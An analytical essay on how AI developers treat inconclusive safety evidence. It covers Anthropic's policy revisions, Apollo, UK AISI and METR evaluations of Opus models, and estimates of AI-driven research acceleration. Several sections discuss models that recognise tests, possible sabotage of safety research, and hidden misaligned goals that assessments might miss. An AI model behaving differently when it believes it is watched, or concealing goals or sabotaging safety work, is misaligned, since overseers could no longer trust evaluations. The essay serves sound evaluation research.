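The main change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was to the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow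 the industry recommendations unilaterally.

An unfavourable reading, which the dates fit, is that Anthropic gave up a promise to stop just as it was losing the ability to show that the promise didn't apply. Anthropic's defence is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. That may well be true, but it was foreseeable in 2023, when the company made the promise. The ambiguity better explains why Anthropic's evidence failed to persuade others than why the company's own commitment had to change.

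The new policy relies more on regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts must review. In an early review in May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The policy has changed four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version in early November. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe once the models reach certain capabilities. Developers would again have to show safety, though only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

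In version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research specifies how to treat doubt. A developer can reach it in either of two ways. Its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI could dramatically accelerate progress. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the earlier rate, and it must be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. Doubt about the rate is therefore resolved against crossing the threshold, while doubt about the cause is resolved in favour of crossing it. This seems sensible, since the rate of progress is easier to measure than its cause.

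### Models that recognise the test

Another problem with testing a model's intentions is that the model may recognise the tests. Apollo Research received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

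A clean test result can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would misbehave in 5% of the scenarios it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. The model being tested behaves well in all 100 scenarios.

| Scenarios recognised as tests | Chance that a misaligned model passes all 100 | Chance that this model is misaligned |
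|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 95 | 77% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the developer has learned nothing from the tests. Apollo in effect said that its own tests might be almost as uninformative and that it had no time to find out.

Anthropic reported Apollo's testing as inconclusive and released Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 based on other evidence. This included three days of testing in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no sabotage of safety research. Anthropic concluded that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was comparable to that of Opus 4.5, and that none of the problems it had found should affect the release.

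The Institute's results also show why a model's failure to mention testing is poor evidence that it hasn't detected a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier models. But when the Institute asked it to identify which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Institute applied its methods to four other models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The researchers simulated an AI company's internal coding assistant and gave the models chances to sabotage safety research. The models could barely distinguish ordinary coding tasks run in the simulation from real use. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests, so much of the models' suspicion probably came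 from the tasks themselves.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when its task makes the model suspicious. If the task would look equally suspicious in real use, the model should behave the same way in both settings. This argument is good for tasks that models actually receive, but it is weaker for a rare, high-stakes opportunity that a developer has never given a model outside a test.

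The number of these cases also depends on how each session is counted, because the model running the test can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the tested model becomes suspicious. A session may then contain one branch with suspicion and one without. Souly and colleagues report whether suspicion appears in the last branch, whether it appears in any branch, and the average over branches. Reporting only the last branch would omit the suspicion that caused the rewinding.

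The Institute found no confirmed sabotage and called this "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in the Opus 4.5 version. Apollo also found nothing serious but did not claim this as evidence. The difference is defensible because the Institute had measured how recognisable its scenarios were and could say how far that weakened its result.

METR's outside review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 rates Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions:

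| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | significant issues | agree |
| The assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | sufficient | agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | significant issues | uncertain |
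| The model's limits make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | significant issues | agree |

The middle two rows are about how strong the evidence is when a search finds nothing. METR agreed that Anthropic had found nothing, but was unsure whether the search would have found a well-hidden goal. METR expected models to recognise the artificial scenarios, and it knew of smaller misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

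METR accepted the overall conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. Under a strict rule of "release only if shown safe", Anthropic would have had to decide without it, although a limited release can provide some of this evidence at lower risk.

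The review also contains a good example of handling missing results. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. People then checked those environments and found that they didn't seem more worrying than the rest. Their check substantially reduced METR's uncertainty, which leaving out the 4% would not have done.

### Other rules for doubt

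OpenAI has also treated models as dangerous when it was unsure whether they were. In July 2025 it applied its safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In November 2026 it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. A safety case has to include reasons why the safeguards required by a precautionary classification are enough, so doubt about those safeguards also counts against release.

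Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical, so that it can prepare while the main verdict is still open. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin should allow for weak tests, safeguards that may not work, and abilities that improve after the assessment. It resembles a laboratory's guard band, but it also has to cover future changes.

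Suppose a score of 60 is dangerous, the test may be off by 5 points, and models gain 4 points a month. A developer who tests every three months should then act at a score of 43 (60 − 5 − 12). If models gain 8 points a month instead, the threshold falls to 31. Faster progress makes this safety margin more useful, but it also puts more harmless models inside it. Testing more often would narrow the margin.

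Setting such a margin requires knowing how a model's abilities will grow. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Setting the EU code's margin is difficult for the same reason, although developers can check past margins against how later models performed.

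### What each default costs

Treating a model as dangerous when tests could not settle the question worked well for ASL-3, where the drawbacks were some blocked questions and a good deal of engineering. At higher levels, one company might be unable to put the required safeguards in place, so the same rule could halt development because of an inconclusive test. The rule could also keep halting development, because if short tests can't separate capable models from dangerous ones, every later model will be undetermined too.

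A rule like that comes under pressure to change. Anthropic considered defining its higher levels so that compliance would be easy, decided that this would defeat the purpose, and removed the unilateral commitment instead. Removing it openly was better than quietly weakening the requirements, but the commitment still lasted only until it became too hard to keep. Binding rules for every developer would remove much of the competitive pressure, but they would not make the tests any clearer, so a regulator would still have to decide how to treat an inconclusive result.

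Counting doubt as safety can also hide the doubt from outsiders. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording may have matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers needed to know how close that guess was to the threshold of two.

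METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A single "pass" for the whole report would have left out the second finding.

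The right default seems to depend on how burdensome the action is. Closer monitoring, another outside review or a sabotage report is a small burden, so "we can't rule it out" should be enough to require it. Halting a release for months needs stronger grounds, though the worse and less reversible the possible harm, the weaker those grounds can be. Developers should also set a date by which they must settle the doubt or decide again, so that neither default becomes permanent by accident.

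### "About twice as fast"

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on incomplete and ambiguous evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

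METR still gave an answer. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an internal index that combines many benchmarks, gave these results:

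| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the bottom row might be low because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, readers can see how much the answer depends on the method. They also get a best estimate, which they would not have if METR had reported only "undetermined".

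The estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. A rough calculation from the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 puts the chance that the true figure is at least 2 at about 40%. The threshold therefore counts as crossed if the evidence only has to leave that possibility open, but not if the evidence has to show it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this study, reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. They may disagree less about the speed than about how to treat an estimate so close to the threshold.

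Later reports can leave out even doubt stated this carefully. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, but gives no range and does not mention well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, includes both details and notes that the result may not apply to more complex work. An assessor can make the doubt harder to drop by putting the range in the same sentence as the estimate.

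Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish their evidence so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts of the conclusion they have to take on trust.
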